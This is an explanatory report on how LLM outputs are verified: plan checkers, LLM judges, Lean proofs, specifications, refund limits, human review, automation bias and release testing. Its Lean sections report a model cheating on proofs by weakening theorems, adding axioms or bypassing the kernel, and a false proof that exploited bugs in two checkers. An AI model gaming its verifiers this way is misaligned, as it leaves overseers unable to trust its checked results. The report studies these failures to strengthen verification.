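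GPT-4's first plan was valid in 40 of 100 planning problems. When VAL, a plan-checking program, reported the errors in each plan and GPT-4 revised it for up to 15 rounds, the number of valid plans rose to 88. When GPT-4 checked its own plans instead, the number rose to only 55.

With VAL, the user gets valid plans for 88 of the 100 problems and knows that the other 12 are unsolved. GPT-4 as judge accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the plans it approved were wrong, compared with 45% of all the final plans. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that 100 such checks would prevent only seven invalid plans from being carried out and would block one valid plan.

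Most of the benefit came from a correct verdict rather than detailed feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when VAL also described the first error.

A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a test on a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, in which an LLM judge correctly judged 79.6% of 500 plans. It did so by rejecting nearly all of them, including 100 of the 103 valid plans. Two of the five plans it accepted were invalid.

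Later work made self-checking more useful. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 the rules for each action and told them to check every step in order. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside verifier, close to what GPT-4 achieved with VAL. But about one in nine final plans were still invalid, and a user without VAL could not be sure which ones.

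Current models plan far better than earlier ones. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks.

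Gemini still failed on 32% of the tasks, a rate that few companies could accept from an unchecked planner. Because VAL discards every invalid plan, a user would receive 245 valid plans and 115 reports of failure. Better models solve more problems, but whether the accepted plans are valid depends only on VAL.

### From format checks to proof checkers

The simplest verifiers check only an output's form or whether it follows a few fixed rules. A mobile carrier's software could confirm that every refund its assistant proposes is a number no larger than the amount charged. This check takes little computation and catches every violation of that rule, but it does not establish whether the customer is owed a refund.

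Tests go further by running a program and comparing its results with the expected ones. They suit code, since a computer can run thousands of them in minutes, but they cover only the inputs the tester chose. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* explains that software isn't continuous, so success on one input is no evidence that a similar one will work. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that works every other day can fail on 29 February. A model that can see the tests may also write code that works only on those cases.

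An LLM judge can assess qualities that no simple program can, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question. But its results are much less certain than a test's, and it may share the generator's mistakes, as the panels of judges did.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. A test could confirm that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for a million values of n, but a proof covers every n. Likewise, a proof can establish that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, including lists no tester would think of.

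### What Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write theorems and their proofs. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. The kernel checks every proof in the same way, whether a professor or an unreliable LLM wrote it.

Until recently, formally proving a major theorem took enormous effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. By mid-November, the company Axiom had a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest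 theorems in mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now use Lean to check a paper.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs.

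None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak statistical evidence for Lean, since a single error had about a 55% chance of occurring in the manuscripts without code anyway. How Lean works is better evidence, because its kernel would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. Lean accepted it because its kernel was missing a check. Lean's creator writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug. An older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug.

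The proof passed both checkers by exploiting a different bug in each, which should rarely happen when bugs are independent. But it had been built to pass both, and its publisher could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A model searching for anything a checker will accept can find a loophole that random errors would almost never hit. A checker's record on honest mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how reliably it checks a capable model's proofs.

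Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them has a formal proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. The compiler or other supporting software could still have bugs, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language. A user who runs these kernels together would be misled by a false proof only if all of them accepted it.

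### Code that comes with a proof

LLMs can also write programs along with proofs that the programs meet a specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code that provably met them. The success rates were 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The sets of tasks differed between languages, so these rates can't be used to rank the languages. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

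Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, provide a newer result on a harder kind of task. They wanted programs that solve every problem of a given type, not just the ones in a test set. In one type, called Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners and uses each one to tighten a single nut. The method works as follows:

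1. A conventional program translates the rules of the planning problem into Lean.
2. A person states which problems the solution must cover. For Spanner, one condition is that there are at least as many spanners as nuts.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol turns a strategy, which the researchers have already checked, into a program.
4. The model writes a proof that the program solves every problem covered by the conditions.
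5. Lean checks the proof and returns any errors to the model for correction.

The model produced a working program and an accepted proof for 12 of the 13 problem types, in 9 to 54 minutes each. It could write the whole proof in a few attempts for seven of these types, but had to prove a series of smaller results for the other five. It never found a proof for the thirteenth type, a transport problem, although its program solved every test problem the researchers tried.

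With only 13 types, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. When a proof fails, an engineer can see that it failed and decide whether to use the program anyway. The success rate therefore measures how often the method is useful, not how likely a program with an accepted proof is to be correct.

Stein and colleagues also had to stop the model from cheating by changing the theorem to an easier one, adding a convenient axiom or bypassing the kernel. Their system confirms that the final theorem is exactly the one they set, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and rebuilds and rechecks everything from scratch.

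### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that an output meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what people need. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* describes an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software disabled it unless the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, and the aircraft slid without its wheels turning, so reverse thrust stayed disabled. A formal proof would have confirmed that the program met its specification, because the specification itself wrongly treated turning wheels as equivalent to being on the ground.

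The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that far more system failures come from circumstances the specification left out or got wrong than from simple coding errors. Formal proof removes the coding errors, so most of the remaining risk comes from the specification.

Tests are also a kind of specification, and usually an incomplete one. METR reported in 2026 that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human programmer could. Some objections concerned the code's quality rather than what it did. Still, a company that accepted every change that passed would have accepted many that its engineers didn't want.

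Writing the specification in a formal language adds another chance of error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

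Nobody could prove that false version, so the mistake would come to light. A mistranslation that makes the theorem weaker but still true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, so a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main theorem would have been wrong about roughly one in eight. OpenAI had never said that the code covered it. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture proves only a corollary.

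Checking a statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a badly defined group would probably have made the theorem false. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

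Proving a theorem is also different from checking someone's argument for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem holds even if the two proofs differ. But a reader who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

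The same gap appears when LLMs translate everyday plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) had GPT-5 convert plans into formal models that a program could verify. The verdicts were right 95.89% of the time, but some of the formal models passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The program's checks were rigorous, but the verdicts also depended on how accurately GPT-5 had translated the plans.

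### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome.

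One argument for this approach is that testing can miss very rare failures, while a proof can cover situations that no tester has tried. A proof also puts the assumptions in writing, where other people can challenge them.

One objection is that medicine, law and conversation have no usable specification. A formula for a correct diagnosis would have to describe diseases, patients and how symptoms mislead doctors. Lawyers disagree about what a statute requires, and courts sometimes change their interpretation. In conversation, the right reply may depend on what the other person already knows. A world model of a hospital could easily omit the cause of the next accident, just as the A320's designers overlooked a wet runway.

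One reply is to specify only the failures that matter most. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* gives the example of a radiotherapy machine, which may sometimes be unavailable but must never give a patient an overdose. The carrier could similarly require that its assistant never show account details to someone who hasn't logged in and never issue a refund above the amount charged. Ordinary software outside the LLM can enforce both rules, whatever the model writes. Samani and Atkeson likewise recommend an independently verified mechanism for errors that matter even when rare.

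This reply works well for actions and less well for advice. Suppose the dosing adviser from the earlier example is wrong in 1% of cases. A program could block every dose above the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. But to reach the break-even rate of 0.01%, 99% of the adviser's errors would have to break such a written limit. A dose of the wrong drug would get through if it was within the limit. The limits would still be worth having because they would block some of the most dangerous errors.

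Another reply is that AI is making formal work much faster. Proofs that took years now take days, so engineers could verify far more software, and models could draft the specifications too. But people still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want, and a model's draft may contain the same misunderstandings as its code. The 5,600 lines of unchecked definitions suggest that proofs are already being produced faster than people can read what they prove.

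A good specification has one large advantage over testing the model itself. A measured failure rate no longer applies once the provider replaces the model, but a sound verifier enforces the same rules on the new model's outputs. Engineers can therefore spend years improving one specification, adding a rule each time an accident reveals a gap. The company still has to measure how often each new model fails in ways that no rule covers.

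## Limiting the damage of an error and relying on human review

Some errors break no rule that software can check. For example, a mobile carrier's refund assistant may pay back a roaming charge that the customer owed, in a permitted amount and to the right account. The carrier can't prevent every such error, but it can limit how much each one costs and have staff look for them.

Samani and Atkeson treat this as the old engineering problem of building a dependable system from undependable parts. They list six ways a system can change how much it relies on an LLM. The table applies them to a carrier that lets its billing assistant pay refunds.

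| Dimension | What the system decides | Example for refunds | What the carrier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the LLM or something else does the job | A fixed rule refunds exact double charges | A rule or a person able to do it |
| Influence | How much weight the LLM's answer gets | The billing record counts for more than the LLM's estimate | Other information to combine with the answer |
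| Invocation | When to ask the LLM | Only when the fixed rules don't settle the request | A way to continue without asking |
| Oversight | Whether to check an answer before using it | Staff check large refunds | Someone or something to check it |
| Persistence | Whether an answer already in use stays in use | Staff can cancel a refund for a week | A way to undo it |
| Latitude | Which options the LLM may choose from | No refund above a set limit | Software that enforces the limit whatever the LLM writes |

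The last column matters most in practice, because a carrier that has dismissed its billing staff and has no fixed rules to use instead can't rely on the assistant any less, however badly the assistant performs.

### Setting the limits

Suppose that a staff check costs $4 and catches 80% of wrong refunds, and that a wrong refund costs the carrier its full amount. A check is worth making if

e · c · L > k

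Here e is the assistant's failure rate, c is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the refund amount and k is the cost of the check. The assistant can therefore pay refunds up to k/(e · c) on its own, and staff should check anything larger. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the limit is $1,000 for double charges (0.5%), $250 for partial refunds (2%) and $33 for roaming charges (15%).

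Making refunds reversible raises these limits. The assistant could enter each refund as a credit that staff can cancel within a week. If they find half of the wrong credits in that time, an unchecked error costs half as much on average, and each limit doubles. Staff would have to search for these errors themselves, because customers who receive too much rarely complain.

The limits are only as accurate as the failure-rate estimates used to set them. Samani and Atkeson warn that a system gets outcome data only for answers it uses or checks. If staff never look at small refunds, nobody will notice when the assistant starts getting them wrong. The carrier could have staff check a random one in 20 small refunds and count each error they find as 20. It should also re-estimate the failure rate after every model update, or at least give older results less weight.

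Evidence that adjusting how much a system relies on an LLM improves results comes mostly from search and optimisation. Samani and Atkeson describe BORA, an optimiser that uses an LLM's suggestions only when its own search stalls. The best values it found were up to 67% higher than those found by an optimiser that relied on the LLM alone. Another system, CALIPER, tested an LLM's advice against measurements before using it. When the advice helped, CALIPER did as well as a system that always followed it, and when the advice did harm, CALIPER did better.

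### Errors too rare to estimate

Now suppose that the assistant misplaces a decimal point once in 100,000 refunds and pays $4,500 instead of $45. At 10,000 refunds a month, this would happen about once in ten months, so a monthly failure rate would almost never show it. Samani and Atkeson describe three kinds of independently verified mechanism for such errors:

- A validator checks an answer before use, as in the earlier rule that no refund may exceed the original charge.
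- A filter changes the action as the system carries it out. It could reduce an excessive refund to the permitted maximum.
- A runtime monitor watches the system as it runs and switches to a fallback before a limit is broken. It could send all further refunds to staff once the day's total nears $10,000.

The daily cap guards against failures that happen together. If an outdated policy document led the assistant to pay $30 to each of 5,000 customers, every payment would be within the limit for a single refund, but the carrier would lose $150,000. With the cap, it can lose at most $10,000 a day, even if every refund is wrong.

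These mechanisms don't help a customer whose valid claim the assistant refuses, because a refusal costs the carrier nothing and breaks no limit. The carrier needs to let that customer reach a person. The system can also ask for help. KnowNo, a robot planner that Samani and Atkeson discuss, uses conformal prediction to keep a set of plausible actions and asks the user to choose if more than one remains.

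### Human review has its own failure rate

Companies often describe a system as safe because a person reviews its output, but reviewers also make mistakes. If the model is wrong on a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors but spoil a share w of the right answers, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If a model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers correct 80% of its errors without making any right answers wrong, review reduces the error rate to 0.4%. If the reviewers also make 1% of the right answers wrong, the final rate is about 1.4%. For a model that is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time, these reviewers would add more errors than they removed.

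*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of mistake. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

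The published counts imply that the LLM was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Accepting all its answers would have been more accurate than the doctors' final decisions. If we treat the doctors as reviewers, they caught 31 of the LLM's 92 wrong answers and ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. That gives a c of 34% and a w of 10%. Doctors would probably do better with real patients, whom they can examine and question.

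In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with an LLM than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Even with the LLM's help, they did not clearly outperform the LLM alone.

### Why reviewers catch fewer errors as models improve

Reviewers don't read every case with equal care. Suppose they read a share a of cases closely and catch a share d of the errors in those, and skim the rest and catch a share s. Then

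c = a · d + (1 − a) · s

When errors become rare, a reviewer's attention tends to fall. If close reading takes two extra minutes per output, a reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes when 2% of outputs are wrong, but only about every 17 hours when 0.2% are. It is hard to stay attentive for that long. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review covering aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency about automation by how people divide their attention.

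More fluent output lowers s, because a wrong answer no longer looks wrong at a glance. In an invented example where d stays at 90%, a falls from 80% to 20% and s from 20% to 5%, c falls from 76% to 22%. Cutting the model's error rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, would then reduce the errors left after review only about threefold, from 0.48% to 0.16%. This is why a company can't measure c once and keep using it.

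The dermatology study has the clearest evidence that convincing errors are harder to catch. When a doctor was right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language itself makes errors harder to catch, but found no study that had tested this directly.

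Experiments with other kinds of AI also show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. The same review describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Out of 560 judgments in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice led pathology experts to correct 29 wrong ones but abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

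*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work than when paid online participants judged matters they had no stake in. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

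*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites two remedies for over-reliance. Explanations reduce it if they make checking an answer easier than working it out unaided, but can otherwise increase it. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. The dermatologists did this but still missed two-thirds of the LLM's errors.

The advice in these experiments was wrong 12.5% of the time for the dermatologists and 30% for the radiologists, far more often than a good product's would be. The results therefore can't show what share of errors reviewers would catch if one output in 1,000 were wrong. A company could measure this by planting known errors among its real cases. The planted errors would also give reviewers something to find, which may keep them more alert.

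### When the model reviews the person

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an LLM checks the clinicians' work, rather than the usual reverse. It reads their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one is an alert that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians make the decisions, so an LLM error harms a patient only if the clinician acts on it.

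*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. This amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

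OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewing doctors agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Because they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement would probably hide a real effect more than create a false one. But they judged the visits from written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

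At first, clinicians did little about the red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. The share fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool faster and more dependable, coached clinicians, and showed them how they compared with colleagues.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Their randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The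 recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged 92% to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. Ignoring good advice was therefore a bigger problem in this trial than following bad advice. The trial included no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why the benefit was small. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

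### The check that lawyers skip

Review can fail when reviewers ignore alerts or when they skip a check altogether, even one that is quick and free. In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup from the nonprofit Free Law Project that shows whether a cited case exists. A developer can use it to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

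Lawyers and people representing themselves still file invented citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of such cases, had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

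The database can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it omits fake citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings were written with help from LLMs. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

Sobel, Liu and Park measured the rate of invalid citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before lawyers had LLMs. Even several thousand invented cases could go undetected among so many human errors.

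*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and found a sharp rise in ones that don't exist. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Since people skip the lookup, courts or the makers of drafting software could run it automatically on every document. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test from brief excerpts with planted errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases caught every non-existent citation in the test, but only 84% of the citations that misrepresented what a real case said. Hicks notes that someone still has to read the case carefully to find that kind of error, which takes much longer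 than a lookup.

### When checking costs as much as the work

If a person needs time T to do a task and time V to check the model's version, and has to redo a share r of cases, the model saves time only if

V + r · T < T

Suppose a billing dispute takes staff six minutes to settle. If checking the assistant's answer takes two minutes and staff redo 10% of cases, the average falls to 2.6 minutes. If checking takes five and a half minutes because staff have to read the whole account, the average is 6.1 minutes, and the carrier would do better without the assistant. *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 took longer over patient-care tasks but scored higher on them.

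The dosing adviser from the earlier example saves $5 per use. If a clinician costs $60 an hour and takes five minutes to check a dose, the check uses up the whole saving. The clinician would also have to catch 99.5% of the model's errors to reduce the error rate from 2% to the break-even rate of 0.01%.

A hospital in that position could use the model as Penda does, with the clinician choosing the dose and the LLM checking for mistakes. This saves no labour, since consultations in the Penda trial took a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool. But the LLM cost only four cents per patient, so it would not have to prevent many errors to pay for itself.

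## How LLM systems are tested and released in practice

Penda's clinics know a lot about how their tool performs, because researchers compared tens of thousands of visits and reviewed 1,000 of its alerts. Most companies know only what their own engineers have found, and they rarely publish it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what those engineers do in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 responses to an online survey. Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Some of these agents served hundreds of people, and others more than a million a day.

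### What teams check

Respondents could skip any question, so the number of answers varies.

| Question | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | At most ten: 68%. Fewer than five: 47% | 60 survey respondents |
| How do you evaluate it? (several answers allowed) | People check outputs: 74%. An LLM judge: 52%. Fixed rules: 42% | 31 survey respondents |
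| Who mainly uses it? | Employees: 52%. Customers: 40%. Other software: 8% | 67 survey respondents |
| Do you have a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected outputs? | No: 15. Yes: 5 | 20 interviewed teams |

Of the five teams with a benchmark, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The other 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Some teams said building a benchmark would take months of expert labour, or that every client needed a different one. Teams can also take a long time to discover errors. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval for clinicians, and the team learns of some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

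The teams compensate by giving their agents little freedom. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent follows a fixed workflow. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. Other agents can read a company's systems but not change them, or can make changes only in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy where software checks the result first. Errors also have less chance to build up in short runs.

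These percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees partly through their own professional networks, and recruited survey respondents through an AI summit, a meetup, an online course and social media. About 61% of the survey respondents built their agents with ready-made frameworks, but only three of the 20 interviewed teams did. The samples are also small, so even if the 31 people who described their evaluation methods had been a random sample, the true share relying on human checks could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Surveys by software vendors are often larger, but the vendors have tools to sell and may mostly reach their own customers.

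The study also leaves out projects that failed before release. Short workflows may be why the released agents succeeded, but the abandoned ones may have had short workflows too. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so teams may since have loosened their limits.

### From a changed prompt to a rollback

Suppose a mobile carrier wants its billing assistant to handle roaming charges better. The table shows a typical sequence of steps, plus a random check at the end.

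| Step | What the carrier does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | An engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions and tries a few conversations | Whether the change works at all |
| Small test set | The engineer runs 50 questions with answers that experts have approved | Whether the change broke something that used to work |
| Internal release | Staff use the new version first | Which faults show up in the requests staff make |
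| Partial release | 5% of customers get the new version | Whether complaints or handovers rise sharply |
| Monitoring | Software logs every conversation, and an LLM judge scores it | Whether anything suddenly changes |
| Rollback | The carrier restores the old version if something goes wrong | Nothing new, but fewer customers meet the fault |
| Random check | Staff grade a random sample of real conversations | The failure rate |

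Only the random check gives a failure rate. If the assistant passes all 50 test questions, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 6% on that rate, but only if the questions resemble real requests, which they usually don't. Pan and colleagues found that teams in several fields start with a small set of approved answers, collect conversations with users, and add to the set with experts' help. If they add mostly past failures, the set gets better at catching old faults but becomes less like ordinary use. Engineers also tend to rewrite the prompt until every test passes, which makes a perfect score less informative. Prompts keep growing as teams add rules and exceptions, and a new rule about roaming could easily change an answer about refunds. About 12% of the surveyed agents had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens.

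A partial release tests the assistant on real customers, but detecting a modest change takes a long time when the release is small. If the carrier has 500 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 25 a day. If it raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%, the carrier needs about 2,400 conversations with it, or three months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming staff grade every conversation. If the carrier only counts complaints, and one failure in ten leads to a complaint, it needs about 24,000 conversations, which would take more than two and a half years. A version that fails 30% of the time would produce seven or eight failures on its first day, so a partial release can detect a severe problem quickly if someone reads the conversations.

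At least two of the interviewed teams, including the one with the insurance agent, combine monitoring with random checks. An LLM judge scores its confidence in each output and sends the doubtful ones to experts, who also check a random share of the rest. Suppose the carrier does this with 10,000 conversations. The judge sends 1,000 to staff, who correct any errors. Staff then check 300 of the other 9,000 at random and find three wrong answers. The estimated failure rate among those 9,000 is 1%, or about 90 wrong answers, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 260. The interval is wide, but the estimate comes from real use and doesn't depend on the judge being right.

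A company whose staff review every output can also estimate how often the agent fails by recording the decisions they already make. If staff reject 5% of the agent's suggestions, and catch 80% of its mistakes as measured with planted errors, the agent fails about 6% of the time, provided that they never reject a good suggestion.

Pan and colleagues report that newer models sometimes broke agents built around an older one, and that one team had to keep running old models alongside new ones. If the provider has withdrawn the previous model, developers may be unable to roll back.

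### Incidents that a small test could have prevented

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners was advising them to break the law. For example, it told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. Journalists found these errors by asking ordinary questions. If the chatbot got 10% of such questions wrong, a lawyer who checked 50 answers before launch would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error.

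Election answers were just as easy to check in advance, because states publish their deadlines and voting rules. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers used popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a factual error or outdated information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. At an error rate of 13.9%, a test of 50 questions would have had less than a 0.1% chance of finding no errors. Developers would have had to repeat the test throughout the campaign, because some of the answers had gone out of date.

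Error rates varied widely between products. About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming each product gave the same number of answers. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

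Other election tests in 2026 produced very different figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about elections and other news. CyberScoop describes follow-up tests of two models in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
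|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | An answer that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
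| Three-state follow-up, both models | An error | 0% |
| Three-state follow-up, ChatGPT | An incomplete list of candidates for governor | 88.9% |

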